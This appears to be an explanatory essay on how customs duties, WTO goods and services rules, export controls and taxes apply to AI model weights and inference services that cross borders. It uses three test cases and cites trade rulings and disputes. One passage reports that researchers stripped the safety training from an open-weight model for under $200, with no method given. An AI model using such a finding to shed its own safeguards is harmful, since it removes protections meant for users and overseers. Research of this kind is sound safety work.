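# Can trade, customs and tax law reach AI models and inference services that cross borders?

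## How AI models cross borders, and what the law can take hold of

AI models cross borders in two main ways. A developer can publish a model as a file, which people in other countries copy and run on their own machines, or it can keep the file on its servers and answer requests that customers send from abroad. Existing law on cross-border commerce includes customs duties, the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), taxes on consumption and business income, export licences, sanctions, import bans, and rules on sending personal data to other countries. Legislators and negotiators wrote most of it with cargo, travellers and ordinary contracts in mind. How much of it fits AI depends on what travels, where the computing happens and who pays whom.

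### Weights and inference

A present-day AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running the trained model to answer a query is called inference, and each query costs very little. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run inference without the developer's help or knowledge.

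Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and it fits on an ordinary hard disk. K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download the weights. Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, since the developer usually keeps the training data and code private and may attach conditions. Moonshot's licence, for instance, requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months.

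Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights and sell hosted access through a website or an API, which lets one program query another. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and change. For cross-border law, the step at which outsiders can obtain the weights matters far more than the others.

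### A copied file and a query answered abroad

Once a user in another country has downloaded a model, they need nothing further from the developer, and no further traffic crosses the border. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which host most public models, can take a model down. This stops many casual users, but copies already stored or reposted elsewhere remain. The developer cannot force an update on those copies, and the people who hold them can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

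With hosted access, the weights stay where they are, and small messages go back and forth for as long as the customer keeps paying. Lu (2026) assumes prompts of between 10 kilobytes and 1 megabyte in *GreenPassport*, a method for estimating the carbon footprint of such traffic. Even the largest of these is about 1.5 million times smaller than the K3 file. Every message passes through a company that knows the account, can refuse the request, and can change the model for all its users at once. A government therefore has a chance to intervene with every query, whereas with a download its only chance is before publication.

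The two forms mix when companies sell hosted access to open-weight models. Within hours of K3's release, seven providers were selling such access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for these services, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A firm that uses an open-weight model may well never download it, and for legal purposes it is then the customer of a hosting company, possibly one in a third country.

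### Three test cases

Three cases cover most of the ways AI models cross borders in practice. In each, the lab that developed the model is in country A and the firm that wants to use it is in country B.

| | What crosses the border | Where the model runs | What the firm in B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The download case | One copy of the weights, which the lab has published | The firm's own or rented machines | Nothing |
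| The hosted case | Queries from B, answers from A | Servers in A | $100,000 a year to the lab in A |
| The local-server case | The lab's closed weights, which go to its own servers in B | Servers in B | $100,000 a year to the lab's subsidiary in B |

For a business, $100,000 is a modest sum. At K3's prices, it buys about 33 billion input tokens or 6.7 billion output tokens.

In the local-server case the sale itself is domestic, because buyer, seller and servers are all in B. The weights still cross the border once, within a single corporate group, as does any money the subsidiary later sends home. The nearest everyday parallel is Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which runs other companies' closed models in its data centres around the world. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, customers can choose between processing in one region, within a wider geography, or anywhere, and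 AWS recommends the narrower settings to those subject to data-residency rules. Unlike the lab's subsidiary, AWS is an independent host, so there is one more company the law can reach.

### Why a border catches less data than cargo

A ship carrying machine tools has to stop at a port, where the importer declares their product code, value and country of origin. A customs officer can hold the container until the importer pays the duty or produces the licence. This control works because the goods are in one place and the importer wants them.

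Data crosses borders in packets, usually encrypted, and nobody declares it at a port. A network operator can see an address and a volume, but not whether the bytes are model weights, a film or a backup. Unlike an exporter of machine tools, Moonshot still has its weights after someone abroad copies them, so there is no shipment to send back, and a state that seizes one copy changes very little. A free file also has no invoice, and a duty of ten per cent of its price would be zero.

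Different national laws may apply to copies of the same model file in different places. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) asks what European regulators should do if a developer broke European privacy law when training a model and someone else later adapts a copy for a local purpose.

With hosted access, even the place of the transaction is uncertain. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a guide for API customers, explains that a query may run in any available geography by default. The customer can require processing in the United States at 1.1 times the standard rate, which would raise the $100,000 in the hosted case to $110,000. Otherwise the lab in A may well compute the answer in country C, and the customer can learn this by checking a field in the response. Lu points out that a customer may see only the name of an API, while the provider knows the route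 and the hardware but may disclose only part of it. A rule based on where the computation took place is therefore hard for the customer to follow, and the provider can easily change the outcome by moving the computation. Rules based on the customer's address or the seller's seat are more practical, since both parties usually know those.

### What a state can still reach

The companies and people around the model do have fixed locations, and most enforcement runs through them:

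- The provider has offices, bank accounts and employees, and the government of the country where they are can give it orders. It was an American order of June 2026 that led the lab Anthropic to switch off two models for all users, as Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes, until Washington lifted it about three weeks later, according to the broadcaster DW.
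- The paying customer keeps accounts and files tax returns. Its government can require it to report the purchase, to pay tax on it, or not to buy at all.
- Banks and card companies can refuse payments to a named seller, or report them. They see the parties and the amount, and nothing of the queries.
- Cloud hosts rent out the computers on which most large models run, and can check who their customers are and cut them off.
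- App stores can remove an app in one country. This does little against a service that also works in a browser.
- Network operators can block a website or an API address. Users with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country, can often get round the block.
- Chips are cargo. They have serial numbers and pass through customs, and a model the size of K3 needs several of the most advanced ones merely to hold its weights in memory.

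Writers on AI governance have taken the most interest in cloud hosts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews proposals that these hosts should check their customers' identity, as banks do, and keep records and enforce rules for the state. Ansari thinks the idea carries over from training to inference in principle but is harder to apply in practice. A training run involves one large customer and a job that lasts for weeks, whereas inference involves enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs, and monitoring them intrudes much further on privacy.

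What the law can reach differs considerably across the three cases. In the local-server case, B can reach nearly everything: the subsidiary, its staff, the servers and the customer. In the hosted case, A can reach the provider, while B can reach the customer, the payment and the network. A is in the stronger position, at least for stopping the service. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the producing state can withdraw access in days.

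The law has the least to work with in the download case. A can act against the lab only before release, and B has no seller or payment to act on. B can still forbid the firm to use the model, and it can reach the cloud company if the firm rents its machines, but if the firm uses its own hardware, no outsider has anything to report. Ansari also concludes from the literature that rules that work only through the big cloud companies leave open-weight use ungoverned. That may be a little overstated for the largest models, which few firms can run themselves, but it is certainly true of small ones that fit on a laptop.

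### Some legal distinctions

A customs duty, or tariff, is a tax that a state charges because something is imported. An internal tax falls on domestic and foreign suppliers alike. The main example here is value added tax (VAT, called GST in some countries), a tax on consumption that sellers collect. If B charged ten per cent in the hosted case, a duty would add $10,000 to the foreign lab's price and nothing to a domestic rival's, while VAT would add $10,000 to both. WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but this moratorium lapsed in March 2026 (Jose, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, 2026). VATupdate expects the lapse to reopen the argument about how to distinguish duties from VAT (*WTO 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026).

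Goods and services come under different WTO agreements. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, members have agreed to ceilings on their tariffs. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a member opens its market mainly in the sectors it has chosen to list. Software on a disk is a good, at least as far as the disk goes, while a query answered by a foreign server looks like a service. A weights file is harder to classify because it is a finished product that the recipient keeps, yet it has no physical form. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, treats the classification of generative AI as unresolved, rejects a general "goods" label as untenable, and starts its analysis from the rules on services.

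Export controls apply mainly to items. A government decides that a certain chip, program or body of technical data may not go to certain places, people or uses without a licence. Sanctions apply to parties. If B's firm is on A's sanctions list, the lab in A may have to refuse it even a basic chatbot subscription, although no licence rule covers chatbots. Export controls are harder than sanctions to apply to hosted access, because they need an item that moves. Existing export rules deal readily with the release of a file, but not with a live service. Hoefer asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of inference, or the capability itself when a foreigner queries a model through an API.

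### The four ways of supplying a service

GATS divides trade in services into four "modes of supply", according to where the supplier and the customer are at the time. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013) gives examples such as distance training and foreign-owned banks. The AI equivalents are these:

1. Cross-border supply: a firm in B sends queries to a lab's servers in A and gets answers back. This is the hosted case.
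2. Consumption abroad: a researcher from B spends a month in A and buys a subscription there.
3. Commercial presence: the lab sets up a subsidiary in B, which sells access to customers there. This is the local-server case.
4. Presence of natural persons: the lab sends an engineer to B to adapt a model at a client's office.

The modes matter because a country makes its promises separately for each. It may have opened a sector to foreign subsidiaries and promised nothing about supply from abroad, or the reverse. The test of where the two parties are points to cross-border supply when the customer never leaves home, although the boundary between the first two modes can blur online, since one could describe a query as the customer's visit to a foreign server. The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* gives a similar, older example of an American architect who sends plans to a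 client in Singapore. *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, a study of how WTO law treats online platforms, reports that governments thought cross-border supply insignificant for most services when they negotiated GATS in the early 1990s. It is now the ordinary way to buy AI from abroad. The download case does not clearly fit any of the four modes, because the lab has no customer in B and may not know that the firm exists.

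### What to ask of each instrument

Customs duty is simple to apply to a crate of chips. The crate's arrival triggers the duty, the importer must pay it, and customs officers hold the crate if the importer does not pay. None of this carries over automatically to a model file or a stream of answers from an inference service. So for each instrument, from tariffs to data-transfer rules, we need to ask what triggers it, who must act, and what happens if they do not.

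## Customs duties on software, downloads and AI services

Importers declare their goods on a form that customs law calls an entry. Customs officers use it to find the rate for the product and its country of origin, then multiply that rate by the customs value. At 5%, an importer of chips worth $100,000 owes $5,000. When the import is a model file or a stream of answers, almost any line of the form may have to be left blank.

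### The three cases on a customs form

Suppose B sets a duty of 5% on imported AI and expects the same form.

| What enters B | Customs value | Duty at 5% | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crate of chips | $100,000 | $5,000 | None |
| The download case: one free copy of the weights | $0 | $0 | No price, and nobody files an entry |
| The hosted case: a year of answers | $100,000, if the bill counts as the value | $5,000 | No tariff line and no moment of arrival |
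| The local-server case: the sale to the customer | None, because the sale takes place inside B | $0 | Only the weights and the servers crossed the border, inside one company |

Tariff classification fails for hosted AI services. Nearly all countries build their tariffs on the Harmonized System, an international list of more than 5,000 product groups. The list covers chips, computers and storage media, but not queries. A simple form of the problem arose when an importer in South Dakota asked American officials how they would classify a weekly newspaper sent from Mongolia as a computer file. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an electronically transmitted computer file, from Mongolia* (1993) gives the tariff number as "None".

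Customs value is hard to determine in all three cases. Customs officers normally use the price the buyer paid, which is zero in the download case. When there is no sale, the valuation rules offer substitutes such as the price of identical goods, but every other copy of the weights is free too. Another substitute is the cost of production, but an officer would have to divide the cost of training by an unknown number of copies.

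In the local-server case, B might try to tax the weights when the lab sends them to its own servers. Under the WTO's Customs Valuation Agreement, customs can accept a sale price between companies in the same group only if their relationship has not distorted it. If the seller will share in the proceeds of later resale, customs must also be able to adjust the price for that. Both conditions apply to the lab and its subsidiary, which makes the weights hard to value. Companies already face this difficulty with licensed software. Brouillard and Terwilliger, two IBM customs specialists, write in *Importing software* that a licence to use a program for a period involves no sale at import, so the importer may have to negotiate a valuation method with each country's customs authority.

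A hosted service at least produces a bill, but it has either no moment of arrival or one for every answer. At Kimi K3's price, $100,000 buys about 13 million answers of 500 tokens each. If every answer were an import, the customer would owe about four hundredths of a cent on each one. In practice B would charge the duty on the monthly bill, which would make it a tax on payments to foreign sellers. Jose notes that some participants in the WTO debate doubt that any state could collect such a duty at the border, and expect that it would end up as an internal tax on consumption or revenue.

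The origin of a product matters because B may charge 5% on imports from one country and nothing on imports from another. A ruling on software gives some guidance. AvePoint, an American company, developed a program partly in the United States and partly in China, where its staff did most of the programming and testing. In *Trade Agreements Act; Substantial Transformation; Country of Origin of Software* (2013), U.S. Customs and Border Protection found the program to be American because engineers in the United States had compiled the separate modules into a working product, which created a new article with a new name, character and use. The American share of working hours, 68%, supported the finding. The agency was applying procurement law, which decides what the federal government may buy, so the ruling does not settle any tariff question, but American customs officers use much the same test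 for procurement and tariffs.

Training is probably the nearest AI equivalent of compiling, since it turns data and code into a working model. On that view, K3 is Chinese wherever it runs. But when an American host runs K3 and sells the answers to a firm in B, one could also argue that the computation creates a new product, an American text. Origin would be even harder to determine if a German company adapted the weights for medical use. The AvePoint test gives no clear result in any of these cases.

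### From magnetic tape to downloads

Customs officers faced a milder version of the valuation problem in the 1980s, when software crossed borders on tape and disk. A tape cost a few dollars, but the program on it could cost thousands, and rules that based the duty on the price paid counted both. On 24 September 1984, GATT's customs valuation committee decided that each country could choose to count only the value of the medium (GATT, *Meeting of 24 September 1984*, 1984). The Council of the European Communities took up this option from 1 May 1985, provided the importer could separate the price of the software from the price of the tape (*Council Regulation (EEC) No 1055/85*, 1985).

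The decision does not apply to sound, film or video recordings, or to media that contain integrated circuits. In 1984 the integrated-circuit exclusion kept computers out, but it now also covers USB sticks and solid-state drives. Uruguay asked the WTO's valuation committee in 2014 to update the decision, and Baker McKenzie's *WTO Committee on Customs Valuation Looks to Update Decision on Valuation* (2014) reports its example, in which customs might value software at $5 on a CD-ROM and the same software at $1,000 on a USB key. At a 5% rate, the duty would be 25 cents in one case and $50 in the other. At the same rate, the duty on the weights of a licensed model worth $100,000 would be a few dollars at most on magnetic tape and $5,000 on a solid-state drive.

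A lab with servers in B can use this difference. Brouillard and Terwilliger explain that when software is already on a machine at import, its price counts towards the machine's customs value, and that importers who tried to separate the two have failed. If the lab ships servers with the weights installed, B can therefore charge duty on the hardware and the model together. If it ships empty servers and sends the weights over the network, B can charge duty only on the hardware, because in their account electronic delivery falls outside customs review.

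Countries apply the 1984 decision differently because it has always been optional. The one-time notification in which WTO members report their practice under it had a submission rate of only 47.4% for 1995–2024, according to Freight News' *WTO Members Note Benefits and Challenges for CVA*.

The United States has gone further for data that arrives by wire. Its tariff schedule lists a few things that are not goods for tariff purposes. In the 1997 edition, published by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), the list includes "telecommunications transmissions", along with business records, articles returned from space, and corpses with their coffins and flowers.

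Customs officials applied the exemption for transmissions to software in 1998. Intellectronix, a company in Pittsburgh, planned to buy program modules from developers in Eastern Europe and India and receive them over the internet. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled in *Internet; Importation; General Note 16(b), HTSUS* (1998) that the modules were merchandise, because Intellectronix would buy and sell them, and that their arrival over the internet was an importation, just as if they had come by ship. But the exemption applied, so Intellectronix owed no duty and did not have to file an entry. The waiver of the entry has the wider effect, because without entries the government has no record of what came in. On this reasoning, a foreign model that an American company buys as a download is an import that Congress has chosen to exempt from duty, though a free one might not be merchandise.

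Under a different part of the tariff law, the International Trade Commission can stop "articles" that infringe American patents from entering the country, but an American court has held that transmitted files are not articles. ClearCorrect, a maker of clear dental braces, had staff in Pakistan design digital models of patients' teeth and send the files to Texas, where the company printed the models and shaped the braces over them. Its competitor Align Technology complained to the commission, which ruled for Align and took "articles" to include digital data. In *ClearCorrect Operating v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one. The majority relied largely on dictionaries from the period of the original statute and held that "articles" are material things. Judge Pauline Newman argued in dissent that Congress had meant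 the commission to deal with unfair import competition in whatever form it took.

A patent holder therefore cannot use the commission to stop the download of weights that infringe its patent, although it can still sue the users in an ordinary court. If the same weights were shipped on a drive, the commission could tell customs to hold it. The ruling does not govern tariffs directly, but the main American tariff laws also use the word "article".

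Indonesia has come closest to taxing electronic transmissions. In 2018 it created tariff heading 99.01 for software and other digital goods delivered electronically, and set the rate at zero. No other WTO member's tariff has a line for downloads. Jose adds that Indonesia has since promised the United States, under a framework trade deal, to remove the lines and suspend the related import declarations.

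### The moratorium and its lapse

In May 1998, at a ministerial conference in Geneva, WTO members agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Few products were delivered electronically at the time, so members gave up little by agreeing. The commitment was temporary, and they had to renew it about every two years. It lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 failed for reasons unrelated to e-commerce, and members revived it in 2001 and 2004. Jose classes it as soft law. Members adopted it outside the agreements that WTO dispute panels enforce, so no government could have brought a case merely because another had broken it.

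Members never defined "electronic transmissions", and they came to disagree about what the moratorium covered. On the narrow reading, which India, Indonesia and South Africa have defended, it covered only the signal, and governments could still tax the content. B could then have charged duty on the content of a model file even while the moratorium was in force. An intermediate reading extended the moratorium to products that people once bought in physical form, such as books, films and software. This would probably have protected a download of weights, but not the answers of a hosted model, which were never sold in physical form. Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and others held that the moratorium covered everything sent electronically, content included, because the signal alone is worth almost nothing. The EU added that many transmissions are services, to which customs duties do not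 apply.

As more trade moved online, the moratorium seemed to cost more. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block its renewal, and members agreed to it only in the last days of the conference. In 2024 they agreed that the moratorium would end with the next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. India and South Africa had stopped insisting that the moratorium expire, and the United States had given up its demand for a permanent ban. The remaining dispute was over how long the extension should last. Brazil and Türkiye would accept two years, as in the past, while the United States wanted almost five, to the end of 2030, so that businesses could plan. Neither side moved, and the moratorium expired. In May Türkiye announced that it would no longer block a temporary extension.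 The General Council, the WTO's main standing body, still ended its meeting of 5–6 October without a decision on the matter, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

No country appears to have used its new freedom to charge duty on transmissions. Jose found no member that had done so by July, four months after the lapse, and expected none to start soon. Jose also suspects that practical difficulties had always done more than the promise to prevent such duties. The earlier lapses support this, since governments were not quick to tax downloads in 2000 or 2004 either, though there was much less to tax then.

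### Promises among smaller groups

Many governments have repeated the promise in smaller groups, usually in its broad form. The largest group is behind the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which 67 WTO members, about 40% of the total, have adopted. Article 11 bans customs duties between the parties on transmissions and their content, and the ban is meant to be permanent. The parties want the agreement added to the WTO's rulebook, in an annex for deals that bind only some members, but they lack the required consent of the whole membership. In March 2026 they therefore announced interim arrangements for applying it among themselves.

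Since then, members have argued more about the WTO's role than about duties. According to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), Pakistan told the General Council in July that it had no problem with the agreement's substance, but objected to the parties using the WTO's Director-General to hold the ratification documents, and the WTO's staff to support the agreement, without other members' consent. India asked what the institutional basis for the arrangements was, and the United States said the agreement was "not a WTO agreement". The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, replied that international law allowed her to take the role. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the coordinators circulated written answers to India in September, but that in October the United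 States criticised Okonjo-Iweala again and the EU defended her. The parties can still bind one another by treaty whatever the WTO's role, but they may find the treaty harder to enforce if they cannot use the WTO's staff and procedures for settling disputes.

A separate group of 23 WTO members promised not to charge one another such duties from 8 May 2026. The United States has preferred bilateral deals. Jose cites an analysis of nine recent US tariff agreements in which Washington obtained promises on digital trade by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Several of the agreements permanently ban duties on transmissions, including their content. Some of the new promises lack the exceptions usual in trade agreements for purposes such as public order, so a government that made one of these may have less room to act than it had under the moratorium.

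Older trade agreements have the widest reach. In *Understanding the potential scope, definition and impact of the WTO e-commerce Moratorium*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Andrenelli and Lopez Gonzalez (2023) found that 95% of the digital trade chapters in regional trade agreements ban customs duties on electronic transmissions, with 102 countries as signatories. They also found that 85% of these commitments would remain in force if the WTO moratorium lapsed.

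Whether B may charge duty in the hosted case thus depends on which agreements A and B share. If B charges labs from some countries but not others, it needs a rule of origin, and providers will have a reason to route their answers through a country with a no-duty promise. The digital protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area is an early attempt at such a rule. It grants duty-free treatment only to digital products that originate in a member state, and an annex sets the criteria for origin.

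### What such duties might raise and cost

Andrenelli and Lopez Gonzalez estimated that the moratorium costs governments $1.3 billion a year worldwide in forgone revenue. This is 0.68% of potential customs revenue on average, or around 0.1% of all government revenue. They started with imports of "digitisable" goods, which are products such as recorded music, films, printed matter and software on disk that now also exist as files. They then excluded imports that governments could not have taxed anyway, because of commitments in other agreements or because they value disks without their content. This left about 67% of the original trade. They also found that in 77 of 106 countries, growth in VAT revenue from foreign digital services would make up for the loss.

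The same paper estimates that if governments applied their present tariffs on digitisable goods to digital services, low-income countries' imports would fall by 32% and their exports by 2.5%. Middle-income countries would lose 6% of imports and 0.4% of exports, and high-income countries well under 1% of either.

These figures date from 2023, before the lapse and before businesses spent much on AI. The revenue estimate is based on goods that used to arrive on paper or disk, so it has little to do with subscriptions to AI models. It also depends heavily on method. In a 2019 paper for the UN trade body UNCTAD, the economist Rashmi Banga put the loss to developing countries alone at around $10 billion a year. Both estimates require guessing what people would have bought on disk if downloads did not exist.

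Jose summarises a broader answer from developing countries. They depend more on customs revenue than rich countries do, and many have weak tax administrations, so the recommended alternatives, VAT and profit taxes, work badly for them. The United States has also threatened retaliation when they tried to tax large digital companies by other means. Some care less about revenue than about sheltering local firms until these can compete, and they cannot afford the subsidies that richer governments pay. For these governments, reducing digital imports is partly the purpose of the duty. The argument's weakness is that digital services are also inputs, so a duty on AI raises costs for every local business that uses it. Probably only countries with large markets could support a domestic rival worth protecting.

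The duty would raise little in the test cases. At 5%, B would need 2,000 firms like the one in the hosted case to raise $10 million, before the cost of collecting it. In the download case, the duty would raise nothing, however many firms were involved. A lab could also avoid the duty by publishing its weights and charging for support, or by opening a local subsidiary.

### American tariff powers and the chip route

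The United States has promised not to tax transmissions and pressed others to do the same, but its president has claimed very wide tariff powers. The widest claim rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president "regulate" the importation of foreign property during a declared emergency. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on nearly all countries. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports under IEEPA does not include the power to tax them.

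The decision matters for AI because "property" in IEEPA is much broader than "article". It might well have covered model files and payments for hosted access, in which case a president could have put a tariff on a foreign AI service by declaring an emergency. After the ruling, IEEPA still allows the government to block a transaction with a foreign provider, but not to charge a fee for permitting it.

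The president's other tariff laws deal mostly with physical trade. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on an "article" whose import threatens national security. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Trump turned to after the ruling, allows a temporary surcharge on imported articles. A court that followed ClearCorrect would not apply either law to answers sent by a foreign AI model. Section 301 also authorises fees on a foreign country's services, so it would be a more natural basis for a charge on foreign AI.

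Trump's proposed tariff on films illustrates these limits. In May 2025 and again that September, he announced a 100% tariff on films made abroad, without explaining how customs would apply it. Studios send finished films as files, which fall under the exemption for transmissions. A film shot in Hungary, edited in London and financed in Los Angeles has no obvious origin, and the price of a cinema ticket or a streaming subscription is not the price of an import. Even before the Supreme Court's ruling, IEEPA would have been a poor legal basis for the tariff, because it exempts information materials, including films. No tariff order followed in the months after either announcement. Model weights would raise all these difficulties, and open weights also have no price.

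Customs law clearly covers chips and servers, because they travel as cargo. Many governments promised in the WTO's Information Technology Agreement of 1996 not to charge duty on computers and chips, but the United States treats its security tariffs as exempt from such promises. In January 2026 Trump used Section 232 to put a 25% security tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempting those for American data centres and some other uses. The tariff also gave the US government a share of certain sales to China, because chips from Taiwanese factories passed through the United States on the way there.

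A chip tariff affects an AI service by raising its costs. Suppose hardware accounts for 40 cents of every dollar the customer pays in the local-server case. If B puts a 25% tariff on the servers and the lab passes all of it on, the price of the $100,000 contract rises by $10,000, twice what the 5% duty on the service would have cost. The tariff also affects the download case, where every other customs charge is zero, because the firm needs machines to run the free weights.

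A chip tariff in B does not apply to the hosted case, since the servers are in A. It raises the cost of AI that runs inside B, whether the provider is foreign or local, but not the cost of the foreign lab's remote service. A government that wanted to build up its own AI industry, or to bring the servers within reach of its courts, would be taxing the hardware it hoped to attract. This is probably why the American tariff of January 2026 spared data centres in the United States.

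## WTO services commitments and the right to keep a foreign model out

A government that cannot easily tax a foreign model at the border may still want to keep it out, perhaps because it thinks the model is unsafe or because a local lab sells a competing one. WTO members have agreed to limit such bans, but their commitments on goods and services differ so much that the same ban could be illegal under GATT and lawful under GATS.

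### A good, a service, or both

If a model is a good, GATT protects it in every member's market, even if that member never considered AI. Each member must keep to its tariff ceilings, may not ban or ration imports unless an exception applies, and must treat imported products at least as well as local ones. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which would cover a mandatory safety test for models, bars compulsory product standards from restricting trade more than necessary.

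If a model is a service, much depends on B's schedule, which lists the sectors it has opened and the conditions it attaches. If B left computer services out, it may ban all foreign AI services, as long as it does not favour one foreign country over another. Exporting countries therefore benefit from classifying models as goods, while cautious importers benefit from classifying them as services. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* treats the classification as a strategic choice for that reason.

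The argument that AI models are goods rests on the recipient keeping the weights, so it fails for hosted access, where the customer never receives the model. A third position is that the rules on goods and the rules on services can apply at once. *The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI-powered products cannot escape either set of rules, and there is a precedent. In the 1990s Canada put an 80% tax on advertisements in magazines that combined foreign articles with Canadian advertising. It defended the tax as a measure on advertising services, a sector it had not committed to open. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 1997 that GATT, the agreement on goods, applied as well, because a magazine is a good.

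The same reasoning would cover servers that arrive in B with the weights installed. The machines are goods, and the access that the subsidiary sells is a service. In the hosted case, mainly the services rules apply. The download case remains unsettled, but most bans would target hosted access, so the services rules matter most in practice.

### Finding the right code

Most WTO members wrote their schedules using a list of about 160 service subsectors that the GATT secretariat drew up in 1991. The list refers to codes in the United Nations' 1991 provisional Central Product Classification. The UN has revised the classification several times since, but the schedules still use the old version, which has codes for fax services but none for search engines.

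The obvious category for AI is computer and related services, code 84. It includes data processing (843), on which at least 77 countries have made commitments, according to Chander's *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, though some of these commitments don't cover the whole code. The hosted case fits data processing well, since an API query follows the same pattern as a firm in 1991 sending its payroll records to a computer bureau and receiving the calculated wages back. The lab in A would rely on B's commitment for cross-border supply or, in the local-server case, on B's commitment for commercial presence under the same code.

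The download case does not fit any code or any of the four modes of supply well. But the website that hosts the file does supply a service, so if B blocks the site, the site's home country may have a claim even though the lab's home country does not.

The difficulty with a general-purpose model is that its uses belong to different sectors:

| What the firm in B does with the model | Nearest 1991 code |
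|---|---|
| Sends data through an API for analysis | 843, data processing |
| Searches documents that the provider stores | 844, database services |
| Has it write a program | 842, software implementation |
| Has it examine a photograph of a skin lesion | 931, human health services |
| Has it translate contracts | 87905, translation and interpretation |

WTO law allows only one code for each service. Under the 1991 classification, the more specific description takes precedence, and a mixed service is classified by the part that gives it its essential character. Chander applies these rules to an app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Medical diagnosis is more specific than data processing, so a country that opened data processing but not health services could probably keep the app out. Chander also argues that a country that has opened medical diagnosis cannot force a foreign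 diagnostic company to use domestic AI, because that commitment includes data processing as an input.

This works for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose subscription may both answer medical questions and translate contracts. Classifying it by what the lab sells, which is text processing, would put every use under a single commitment. Classifying each use separately would let B restrict the medical answers while leaving the translations alone. The first reading seems better for plain API access and the second for a product that the lab advertises to doctors. China made a broad claim of this kind in 2020, when the United States moved against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, it argued that American commitments on advertising, computer, telecommunications, audiovisual and entertainment services all covered the apps.

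### Four obligations

Under the *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1994), a member owes some duties in every sector and others only where it has made a specific commitment.

The main general duty is most-favoured-nation treatment. If B admits hosted models from country C, it must admit like models from A on terms no worse, even if B has listed no commitments. Members could record exemptions from this duty, and trade agreements between groups of countries can depart from it.

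Market access obligations apply only in the sectors a member lists in its schedule. They rule out six kinds of restriction, chiefly limits on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions, the quantity of output and the share that foreigners may own. In a schedule, "None" means the member keeps no such limits, and "Unbound" means it has made no commitment.

National treatment, which also applies to listed sectors, requires B to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than like domestic services and suppliers. The test is whether a rule tilts competition towards local firms, so a rule that is identical for everyone can breach the obligation, and one that treats foreigners differently can be lawful.

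Domestic regulation covers licences, qualifications and technical standards. In listed sectors, B must administer its rules reasonably and impartially, answer licence applications within a reasonable time, and let suppliers ask an independent body for review. The negotiators put off writing rules to keep licences from being more burdensome than necessary. Until those rules exist, a weaker test applies, under which a licence or standard is in breach only if it undermines a commitment, fails criteria such as objectivity and transparency, and was not something other members could reasonably have expected when B made the commitment. Nobody expected AI safety certificates in 1994, so B would have to show that its criteria are sound. Seventy members have since agreed common rules on licensing, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*.

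### Old promises, new technology

B might reply that it committed to opening its data processing market when the term meant work like payroll, and that it never agreed to admit ChatGPT. 經貿法訊 (2024), a Taiwanese trade-law newsletter, expects some WTO members to make this argument about generative AI. Two members have made similar arguments about older technologies and lost.

Antigua and Barbuda, which had a large online betting industry for its size, complained to the WTO in 2003 that three US federal laws made it illegal to offer remote gambling to Americans. In its schedule of services commitments, the United States had promised unrestricted cross-border supply of "other recreational services (except sporting)". It said that it had never intended to open its market to gambling, let alone online gambling. The panel held that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery,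 including mail, telephone and internet, unless the schedule says otherwise. The Appellate Body agreed that the entry included gambling, although the American negotiators had probably not meant it to.

In *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body had to decide whether a ban is one of the six restrictions. The United States argued that its laws contained no numbers and therefore no "numerical quotas". The Appellate Body held that zero is a quantity, so a full ban on a service that a member has promised to admit is a quota of zero. On the American reading, a law that prohibited all foreign services would have escaped the rule.

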